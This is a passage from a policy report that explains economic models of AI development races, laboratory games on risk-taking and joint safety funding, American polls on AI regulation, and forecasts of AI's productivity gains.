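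If the teams know one another's capabilities, and Δ is the leader's margin over the runner-up, the winner's safety level is

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. A's safety level is then the capability gap divided by enmity, or 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. B would have to cut its own safety below 0.3 to win, and a victory that risky is worth no more to B than letting A win (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3). If A raised its safety to 0.8, B could win with a safety level just under 0.5, which is better for B than the 0.4 from A's victory. A therefore takes a 40% risk of disaster to keep B from overtaking it. If enmity rises to 1, A's safety level falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%.

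Armstrong and colleagues' formulas also give the average risk before anyone knows who will lead. The table assumes that capabilities vary at random between 0 and 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
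| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams usually raise the risk because the runner-up is likely to be closer behind. Hostility raises it because losing is worse for each team. Information raises it because a team that knows a rival is close also knows that a small cut in safety will decide the race. A team that knows only its own capability may act even more dangerously, gambling because it knows it is weak. However, when teams know only their own capability and their capabilities differ widely, extra teams reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

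Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could lower enmity by sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) also propose that every competitor promise part of any enormous profit to good causes. If A and B each pledge half the prize to causes they value 60% as much as having it themselves, their effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, and A's safety level rises from 0.6 to 0.96. The promise has to be believable, though, and a winner that powerful might be able to break it.

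### Racing towards an expected loss

In Armstrong's model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy, so winning is always worth something. In later models a disaster can be far worse than that, and in some of them the competitors still race.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry spends more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that they do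 so "because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

This result depends on the assumption that speed and safety compete for the same resources. Restricting computing power therefore has mixed effects. AGI always arrives later when each firm has less computing power, but when there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. A firm that can credibly commit to caution leads its rivals to slow down too. A public project that puts safety first can have the same effect on private competitors, which gives governments a reason to build AI as well as regulate it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say that cautious public entry helps in some environments, so the case for a public project depends on the market it would enter.

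Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds an even worse outcome for two states deciding whether to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the state that deployed first gains V and the other gets nothing. If it fails, both lose D.

payoff from going first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

payoff from letting the rival go first = −(1 − π)D

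The expected loss from a disaster is the same whichever state goes first, so a state goes first whenever πV is greater than I. Suppose the prize (V) is 5, deployment costs (I) are 1, the loss from a disaster is 20, and the chance of safety (π) is 80%. Going first is worth −1 and letting the rival go first is worth −4, so each state rushes to go first even though it expects a loss. If the loss from a disaster is 40, the payoffs are −5 and −8, and the decision is the same. Tan calls the range of prizes for which states race at an expected loss the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens this range, which runs from 1.25 to 6.25 in the first case and from 1.25 to 11.25 in the second.

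The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one state holds back, the other will deploy at the same moment and with the same risk. Tan defends this by saying that the race is already under way. The assumption fairly describes the last weeks of a race between two evenly matched rivals, but it is much less convincing for a rule that both could adopt years earlier, because safety improves with time in Tan's own model and the comparison omits the payoff if neither state deploys.

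Tan also calculates what would stop the race. In the example with a disaster of 20, the loser would have to receive about 44% of the prize. Alternatively, anyone who deployed without a safety certificate would have to forfeit a deposit of twice the disaster's cost, which Tan concedes no company or state could afford. Tan expects a limited accident to change little, because the prize for winning would remain.

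In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show that competing firms may deploy AI too late rather than rush, because each waits to learn from its rivals' experiments. Early deployment is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

### When rivals hold back

Fudenberg and Koh let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, between 0 and 1, while a firm can advance its AI at any speed from 0 to 1. As long as the more advanced AI stays within what safety knowledge can handle, there is no danger. Beyond that point, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If λ is the effective rate at which disaster arrives once the firms race ahead of safety, then

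- when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace
- when λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing can last
- when λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and constant racing cannot

Under pacing, the leader slows or stops until its rival catches up, and both then advance no faster than safety knowledge does. In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing but may still race, because a firm that slows down alone only gives away its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that never does earns 0.340 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.345 if it races.

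The formula gives a further reason to fund safety research. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If the risk beyond the safe point is a constant 0.45, pacing cannot last. If research raises g to 0.8, the boundaries fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and constant racing cannot last at the same level of risk. Nobody in the model chooses g, but a joint fund could raise it. However, Fudenberg and Koh also show that when danger grows steadily as AI outruns safety, racing can persist even if safety progresses very fast.

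The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits, and would hold back more readily if they also cared about harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the results might apply to the United States and China, but they built the model for companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down until safety work catches up, and the heads of several American rivals supported him. One would expect this from firms in the model's middle range, which want to slow down together but not alone. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of companies already in the lead. Both this model and the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are consistent with firms wanting common rules for selfish reasons.

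In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would stop developing superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically important work. In the model, each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe, C, can be much larger than the value of a safe victory, which is set at 1.

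A simplified version with two equally capable states illustrates the result. Suppose that a state that races while the other pauses wins nine times out of ten, and that each has an even chance if both race or both pause.

| Best choice for each state | If the loser gets nothing | If a safe defeat is worth 30% of a victory |
|---|---|---|
| Race whatever the rival does | C below 2 | C below 1.1 |
| Do what the rival does | C between 2 and 22 | C between 1.1 and 15 |
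| Pause whatever the rival does | C above 22 | C above 15 |

In the top row, both states would be better off if both paused, but neither will. In the middle row, a state that trusts its rival to pause should pause too, so inspections and diplomacy can change the outcome. In the bottom row, neither state needs to trust the other. When the states are unequal, Roussel and colleagues find that the leader may pause out of fear of catastrophe while the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake. They also find that doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive.

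Roussel and colleagues concede that the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited. Their result depends on leaders accepting that losing control of AI would be worse than losing to a rival. Their model also makes the choice to pause easier than it would be in practice, because it assumes a pause carries no risk, whereas existing AI systems could still do harm during one.

These models differ from Armstrong's on how information about rivals affects safety. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to the progress they see rivals make. If a firm can hide its progress for a time, it can build a lead before its rival reacts, and beyond a certain delay pacing breaks down unless the risk is very high. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour letting outside evaluators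 report on models before release. Tan finds that reliable monitoring calms a race while both sides are far from the finish, but that near the end it may alarm the weaker side into deploying an unsafe system before it loses. Governments that want transparency would do well to agree beforehand how they will respond to bad news, and perhaps how they will share the prize.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize

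In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure what makes companies race. Three laboratories divide their computing power as in Gan's earlier model and pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three, and finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize.

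A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by enough. For a racing laboratory the required reduction is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × p

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and p is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With Gan's figures this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule that sets one pace for all the laboratories, the required reduction is only r, or 0.25%. The prize drops out because one of them will win it at any pace, and the rule counts the whole hazard, while each racing laboratory counts only the third that it causes.

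| Case | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |

On these figures, removing the prize first eliminates 91% of the extra risk from racing. If the laboratories first take into account all the hazard they cause, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize afterwards eliminates only 39% of the original extra risk. The average of the two shares is 65%, or 44% when the risk of a full-speed takeoff is 25% instead of 75%. The prize therefore matters a good deal in both cases, but its exact share depends on which change comes first and on the risk of a full-speed takeoff, which nobody knows.

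Gan also finds that if only one laboratory slows to the pace set by a common rule, the risk falls about a quarter as much as it does when the rule binds everyone. The laboratory's rivals cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Opponents of national rules can cite this result, although the risk still falls and the rivals also slow down. Gan's laboratories all operate under one government, so the figures apply to countries only by analogy.

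In Gan's model, laboratories respond to better safety research by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk falls from 75% to 66%, compared with 63% if the laboratories kept to their original speed. Raising safety's share of computing power from 5% to 25% at every laboratory lowers the risk to 54%, while the same share under a common rule lowers it to 4%. For the same reason, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that covers safety audits but not speed, does not slow the race in the model. A joint research fund would probably reduce the risk in this model too, but by much more if the countries also agreed on a pace.

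Complete openness is another way to slow the race. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Gan points out that in practice laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and that what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

### The strongest case for staying ahead

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* puts the usual argument for competitiveness in mathematical form. Because states care more about their relative power than about absolute safety, the paper models a state that pauses alone as losing security immediately, while the harm from misaligned AI lies in the future. Each state then cuts alignment work to the lowest level it can tolerate. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from restraint but each does better by racing whatever the other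 does. On its own, the model is a poor argument for racing, because both sides end up worse off.

A better argument is that a secure leader can be careful without losing the race. In Armstrong's formula, the winner takes every precaution when its lead is at least as large as enmity. With enmity at 0.5, if A raises its capability from 0.8 to 1, its lead over B grows to 0.5 and its safety level rises from 0.6 to 1. Tan agrees that a state certain of its lead would stop hurrying and prioritize safety. When enmity is 1, however, the winner takes every precaution only if its lead is large enough that it could do so and still match a rival who took none.

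This supports spending on chips, research and talent, as long as the rival does not match it. It gives less support to cutting safety rules, because in the model a team that skips precautions improves its score without becoming more capable. The argument for relaxing rules is most tempting when the lead is narrow, which is also when the winner is most likely to cause a disaster. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 1, the chance is 90%.

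The best choice also depends on how risky the rival is. In the simplified game between two equal states, suppose the rival is certain to race and carries a 30% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while the more careful state carries a 15% risk if it races and wins. If the careful state pauses, the rival wins 90% of the time and the total risk is 27%. If it races, each state wins half the time and the total risk is 22.5%. Racing is then the better choice however bad the catastrophe would be. This holds whenever the state's own risk is less than four-fifths of its rival's. If both carry a 15% risk, racing raises the total risk from 13.5% to 15%.

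Tan has a general formula for the extra incentive, which he calls the "saviour premium":

D × (π of one's own AI − π of the rival's)

If a disaster would cause a loss of 20, a state that thinks its AI is 80% safe and its rival's is 70% safe has an extra incentive of 2 to deploy it. Since deployment costs only 1, the state would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing.

A rival may also be hostile rather than careless. If a rival's safe victory would be as bad for the loser as winning would be good, the range of C in which each of two equal states should race whatever the other does extends from 2 to about 5. Between 5 and 44, each should race if the other races and pause if the other pauses. Armstrong and colleagues leave out the extreme case of a government that would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. For such a government, no level of risk would justify letting the rival win.

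So the case for staying ahead is sound when the lead is large and hard to copy, or when the rival will race regardless and is clearly more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* disputes that rivals will race regardless, arguing that racing makes them more likely to race. It also argues that advocates of racing overestimate what the winner would gain. In the simplified game, pausing would remove the risk altogether if the rival would also pause, and two equal states should both pause once C is above 2.

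Each side can also believe it is the more careful one. At most one is right, but both would then race. In Tan's formula, the side that fears disaster most has the greatest incentive to hurry. A government that relies on this argument needs evidence about its rival's safety practices, and joint testing is one way to get it.

### Rules that fall on the wrong developer

Regulation can lower safety if it puts the duty on the wrong party. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer, which builds a general-purpose AI, and a specialist, such as a healthcare provider, which adapts it. The developer invests in safety and performance first, the specialist then adds to both, and they share the revenue. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety.

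Suppose without any rule the developer would supply 6 units of safety and the specialist 4, for a total of 10. The regulator then requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 9, which it already exceeds. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 9 even if the developer supplies less, so it can cut its own contribution to 4 units and leave the specialist to supply the other 5, which lowers the total from 10 to 9.

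Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will backfire like this whenever costs rise with the square of investment and both parties would have invested in safety and performance without the rule. A rule backfires only if its minimum is no higher than the level the market would have reached without it. This can happen when the rule covers only the specialist, or when it covers both but sets a low minimum for the developer. It does not happen when the rule covers only the developer. Stronger minimums for both can raise safety and increase both parties' profits, because each can invest without fear that the other will take advantage.

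The result matters for countries that want to host AI companies. They may be tempted to regulate hospitals and banks instead of developers, because developers can leave and hospitals and banks mostly cannot. Countries without frontier developers may have little choice but to regulate hospitals and banks, although a small country's rules will have little effect on what a foreign developer spends. The model does not include rival developers or governments, so it cannot show how much safety would be gained or lost if a strict rule pushed a developer abroad.

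### Unknown risks and imaginary governments

Like Jones's estimates, several of these models depend on a probability of catastrophe that nobody has measured. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% after looking at surveys of researchers, and Gan took 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also adjusted the strength of the incentive to win until the laboratories spent half their computing power on capability research. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, or the takeoff lasts less than 13 months, no strength of incentive produces the assumed race. The models are more useful for identifying which facts matter, such as how quickly a rival could detect cheating, than for predicting the chance of catastrophe.

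These models also treat a state as one person who knows the odds and weighs them consistently. Real governments answer to voters, armed forces and companies that want different things. Roussel and colleagues accept that leaders act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real danger. Laboratory games can test how people respond to known stakes, but a president deciding whether to slow AI would not know the stakes.

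Recent history does not show which model is right. Tan points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, just as researchers were warning of extinction, and sees this as consistent with a race that fear of disaster cannot stop. But governments would also have sped up if they thought the warnings were exaggerated, or if they wanted a mutual pause but did not trust each other to keep it. Credible inspections might change the behaviour of the distrustful governments, but would not change that of governments that do not believe in the danger.

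## What people choose in laboratory games and surveys

Researchers have paid people to play simplified versions of the AI race and of the problem of jointly funding protection. Players often take risks that leave the whole group worse off, although they give more to a common fund than purely selfish players would. In opinion polls, large majorities of Americans favour safety rules even if AI develops more slowly as a result.

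### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

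If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. These payoffs were small compared with the prize of 100 points, worth £2. The player who was ahead at the end won the prize, and players who tied split it.

Each choice of Unsafe raised the risk of a setback, which would make a winner lose everything earned in the race. A player who chose Unsafe every time ran the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. A player who chose it half the time ran half that risk.

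The table compares each player's expected earnings in a race of average length (nine rounds) with the choices the 338 players made from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Expected points each if both always choose Safe | Expected points each if both always choose Unsafe | Share of actual choices that were Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 36% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 44% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 44% |

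Overall, players chose Safe 42% of the time. In the 10% version, two reckless players did slightly better than two careful ones, so racing was not a mistake. In the other versions, two reckless players did much worse, yet players still chose Unsafe more than half the time. The prize explains much of the temptation. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds wins all 100 points. Even in the 90% version, that move has only a 10% risk of a setback and raises expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

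Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. Players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling test, did not predict who would play Unsafe either. The rival's behaviour was a much better predictor, as the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so.

The paper takes its title from the idea that falling behind makes people reckless, but the evidence for this is weaker. The estimate applies to rounds after both players had chosen Safe, and it is statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns may not be causal. They added the 10% version later, and 69% of its players were South African,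 compared with 23% in the 60% version, so part of the difference between the versions may come from who was playing.

If governments and companies behave like the players, a heavier penalty for recklessness may achieve less than good evidence that rivals are being careful. But the game leaves out the main reason for regulating AI, which is that one developer's risk-taking can harm others. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. Players who could also ruin their rivals might have been more careful out of concern for them, or less careful because they no longer bore all the harm themselves.

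Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues ran the same race with seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each model's choices also varied much less than people's did. Claude Opus 5, for example, chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people barely responded to the difference between a maximum risk of 60% and one of 90%.

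These figures are weak evidence of how cautious the models are in general. When the prompt described a company's executive as a risk-taker instead of a cautious person, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Pham and colleagues also found that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the game's rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. If a government used such simulations to forecast how rivals would behave, the results might reflect the wording of its prompt more than the rivals' likely behavior.

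### Paying to avert a shared disaster

Contributing to a safety fund is more like another kind of game, in which a group has to raise a set sum or risk losing its money. Manfred Milinski and co-authors published the best-known version in 2008. Six players start with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds they put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reaches €120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, they may lose all the money they have left.

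When the chance of that loss was 90%, five of the ten groups reached the target. One of ten did at 50%, and none did at 10%. If every player gives a fair share of €20, each keeps the other €20 for certain. A player in a group that gave nothing could expect to keep €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. The groups facing a 10% risk therefore had good reason not to pay, but half the groups facing a 90% risk failed to raise a sum they could easily afford.

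Most estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe in this debate are nearer to 10% than to 90%. Jones can justify heavy spending at a risk of 1% because in his model people's lives are at stake, while players in the game could lose only what remained of their €40. A minister who sees AI risk as a small chance of a moderate loss has the same reason not to pay as the players who faced a 10% risk.

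Players in Milinski's game knew how much their group needed to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied what happens when players don't know this. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group 5 cents, but if the group bought too few, each member lost about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a total for the group and pledged their own contributions, but they didn't have to keep their pledges.

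Some groups of students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, and a spinning wheel determined the exact number after they had paid. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the loss in the same way, either fixing it at €15 or using the wheel to set it between €10 and €20.

| What the students knew | Average proposal for the group | Average group pledge | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
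|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Students who did not know the threshold proposed more than those who did, but gave about half as much. Between 75% and 82% of them bought fewer chips than they had pledged, while 98% of those who knew the threshold bought at least as many as they had pledged.

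Knowing the threshold can give a student a stronger reason to buy chips. If it is known to be 150 and the other nine students have bought 135 chips, the last student can avoid losing €15 by spending €6 on 15 chips. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. A €1 chip then brings its buyer 20 cents, 15 from the lower expected loss and 5 from the payment, although it brings the group €2. The same gap between private and shared benefit leads countries to underfund public goods.

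AI looks more like the games with an unknown threshold, because nobody knows how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous, or how much safety research would be enough to prevent a disaster. If the result carries over, governments that agree AI could be catastrophic may still promise more than they pay. Evidence about where the danger begins could affect their spending much more than further warnings about how terrible a catastrophe would be.

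But that evidence would have to be very precise. Barrett and Dannenberg later tested narrower threshold ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. According to Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, no group avoided disaster when the threshold lay between 140 and 160 chips, but 40% of groups did when it lay between 145 and 155.

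Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a warning halfway through the game could keep a group from failing. They used a version of Milinski's game with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, who would lose 90% of their remaining money if their group fell short of a threshold. When players knew that the threshold was $120, nine groups in ten raised that much. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, three in ten did. Some of the groups that began with this wide range learned after five rounds that the threshold lay between $108 and $132, and seven in ten of them raised $120. Among groups given a vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, four in ten did.

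Each version had only ten groups, so the improvement from three to seven could be chance. The precise warning did reliably increase what players gave in the second half of the game, but only two of the ten groups that received it raised the $132 ($22 a player) that would have guaranteed their safety.

The experiment is a reason to pay early for tests of how close AI models are to dangerous abilities, since a larger fund may be easier to agree on once the results are in. But governments might never get a warning that precise, or might get it too late to act.

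Players were also more generous than the theory of free riding predicts. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that selfish players in the groups that never received a warning would have given about $11 between them, but the groups gave about $101. Voluntary contributions to a joint AI fund could therefore be well above zero and still be inadequate.

Pledges can help when everyone knows the target. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and co-authors in which a computer made three poor players pay the maximum in the opening rounds while three rich ones paid nothing. When players couldn't announce what they intended to give, they largely kept to that pattern. When they could, the rich offered to make up the difference, the poor trusted them, and many more groups reached the target. Rich and poor countries sharing the cost of AI safety would face a similar problem. A fund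 with a fixed budget would give them a known target, even if nobody could say whether that budget was enough to make AI safe.

Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing incentives instead of relying on fear. For example, if treaty members restrict trade with non-members, each country gains by joining as long as enough others do.

The players in all these games had little to lose. Fernández Domingos and Han paid £2 plus a bonus of at most £5, and Hurlstone's players took home about $20 on average, half of it for turning up. Unlike governments, the players did not have to answer to voters or generals, and they could not bargain for years or punish one another. The games are more useful for showing what makes cooperation easier or harder than for predicting how often states will cooperate.

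### What the public says it wants

Large majorities of Americans support AI safety rules when pollsters don't mention a trade-off. In July 2026, 89% of the 1,690 American adults in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards.

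Gallup did ask people to choose between safety rules and faster AI development, in a national survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) dates the survey to September 2025. In it, 80% of American adults wanted the government to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI then developed "more slowly". Only 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing those rules, and 11% were unsure. Among Republicans, 79% chose to keep the rules.

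The result is lopsided enough to hold despite two doubts about the wording. Some people may have been thinking of their personal data rather than dangerous AI, and others may have chosen "maintain" because they prefer to leave things as they are.

*When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) cites an earlier survey, from 2024, in which 75% of American adults preferred safe development to racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

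In April 2026 Change Research, an American polling firm, asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping America's lead over China. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority chose the rules. Republicans were less keen than other voters, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. In the firm's March 2025 survey, most voters also wanted to protect America's lead and slow China down.

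Other polls also show that Americans care about the lead, though less than about safety. In June 2026, 43% of the 3,488 adults in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, including 56% of those aged 65 and over and 26% of those under 30. Another 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Only 12% thought the United States was ahead of China, while 36% thought China was ahead, so some people who say they would give up the lead may not believe the United States has it.

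AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September poll in which about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. About half rated technological innovation as highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). In the same poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. In February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

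Few of these people want to stop AI altogether. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, who had to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the only alternative to a temporary ban was no regulation, they chose the ban by 63% to 17%. Voters who are offered no moderate option may support an extreme one, so companies that oppose every rule risk increasing support for a ban.

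Most polls that force a choice between safety and speed are American, but a joint fund would also need support in other countries. In 2025, the University of Melbourne and KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and roughly three-quarters wanted that to include international laws. These answers do not show whether people would pay for foreign research, and the Gallup and Change Research questions do not mention sharing costs with other countries either.

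AI researchers also lean towards safety. In the 2023 survey that Jones cites for its estimates of existential risk, about 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Most did not specialise in safety, so they had less to gain from more money for safety research than specialists did.

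All the polls are limited because respondents can say yes without giving anything up. "More slowly" could mean a delay of a month or the loss of a decade's growth, and each respondent can assume whichever seems tolerable. Most people in the AP-NORC poll also rated economic growth as highly important. A more demanding question would include a price. For instance, a rule that cost the United States 0.1% of its output would come to roughly $90 a person each year, and respondents could say whether they would pay that for a stated reduction in risk.

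People can also favour a policy without basing their vote on it. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* found that 60% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI but that few considered AI a top issue. Politicians may therefore lose little by ignoring this majority, particularly if AI companies and their investors care much more about the issue than voters do. Fox, who works at the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin, made this point in March 2025. He argued that governments should start by jointly funding alignment research, because it is cheap and does not need the strong public backing that costly regulation does.

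## The measured cost of regulation and the size of the economic prize

Economists cannot confidently estimate how much growth a country would give up by slowing AI down, because forecasts of what AI will add to productivity over ten years range from less than 1% to about 20%. Researchers have measured the cost of regulation more precisely, but mostly for privacy and labour laws.

### How much AI might add

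Many of the forecasts use a formula that follows from a theorem the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

productivity gain = share of work affected × average cost saving on that work

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Daron Acemoglu used the formula in 2024 to produce the best-known low estimate. He took 19.9% as the share of American work that AI could affect, and assumed that companies would find AI profitable for 23% of it within ten years. He also assumed that AI would save 27% of the labour cost of those tasks, and that labour made up 57% of their total cost:

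19.9% × 23% × 27% × 57% ≈ 0.7%

Allowing for tasks that are hard for AI to learn brought his estimate down to about 0.55%, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025).

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same figures for exposed work and for labour's share of costs, but arrives at nearly thirty times as much:

19.9% × 175.1% × 57% ≈ 20%

This calculation leaves out the 23% because it treats all the exposed work as affected. The 175% is a projection from experiments in which AI models helped people with consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It overstates the saving, because a worker who becomes 175% more productive finishes a task in 64% less time, so the labour cost can fall by at most 64%. Using 64% instead gives a gain of about 7%, which falls to 1.7% if companies use AI for only 23% of the exposed work. After the correction, the two estimates' assumptions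 about adoption differ by a factor of more than four, and their assumptions about what AI can do differ by a factor of a little over two.

Acemoglu took his 27% from experiments with early chatbots, and it is now the most outdated part of his estimate. In October 2026 he acknowledged that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, had arrived faster than he expected, but maintained that businesses were still slow to adopt them. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that adoption is growing rapidly but that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on national productivity appears small so far. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a research firm, disagrees. According to Fortune (2026), he told clients that AI was already making "a large contribution", citing rising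 output and falling employment in the information and communication industries. But those industries are among the heaviest users of AI, so they are a poor guide to the rest of the economy.

Other forecasts lie between the two extremes, including the range that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published in *Miracle or Myth?*. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with more optimistic inputs. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) lists their range beside Acemoglu's final figures. The bank BMO reports that Anthropic, a leading AI developer with an interest in optimistic forecasts, lowered its estimate in early 2026, and that most private-sector economists expect much less.

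| Forecast | Percentage points added to yearly growth | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 | 0.5–0.7% |
| Most private-sector economists (US output per hour) | 0.1–0.3 | 1–3% |
| OECD | 0.25–0.6 | 3–6% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68–1.3 | 7–14% |
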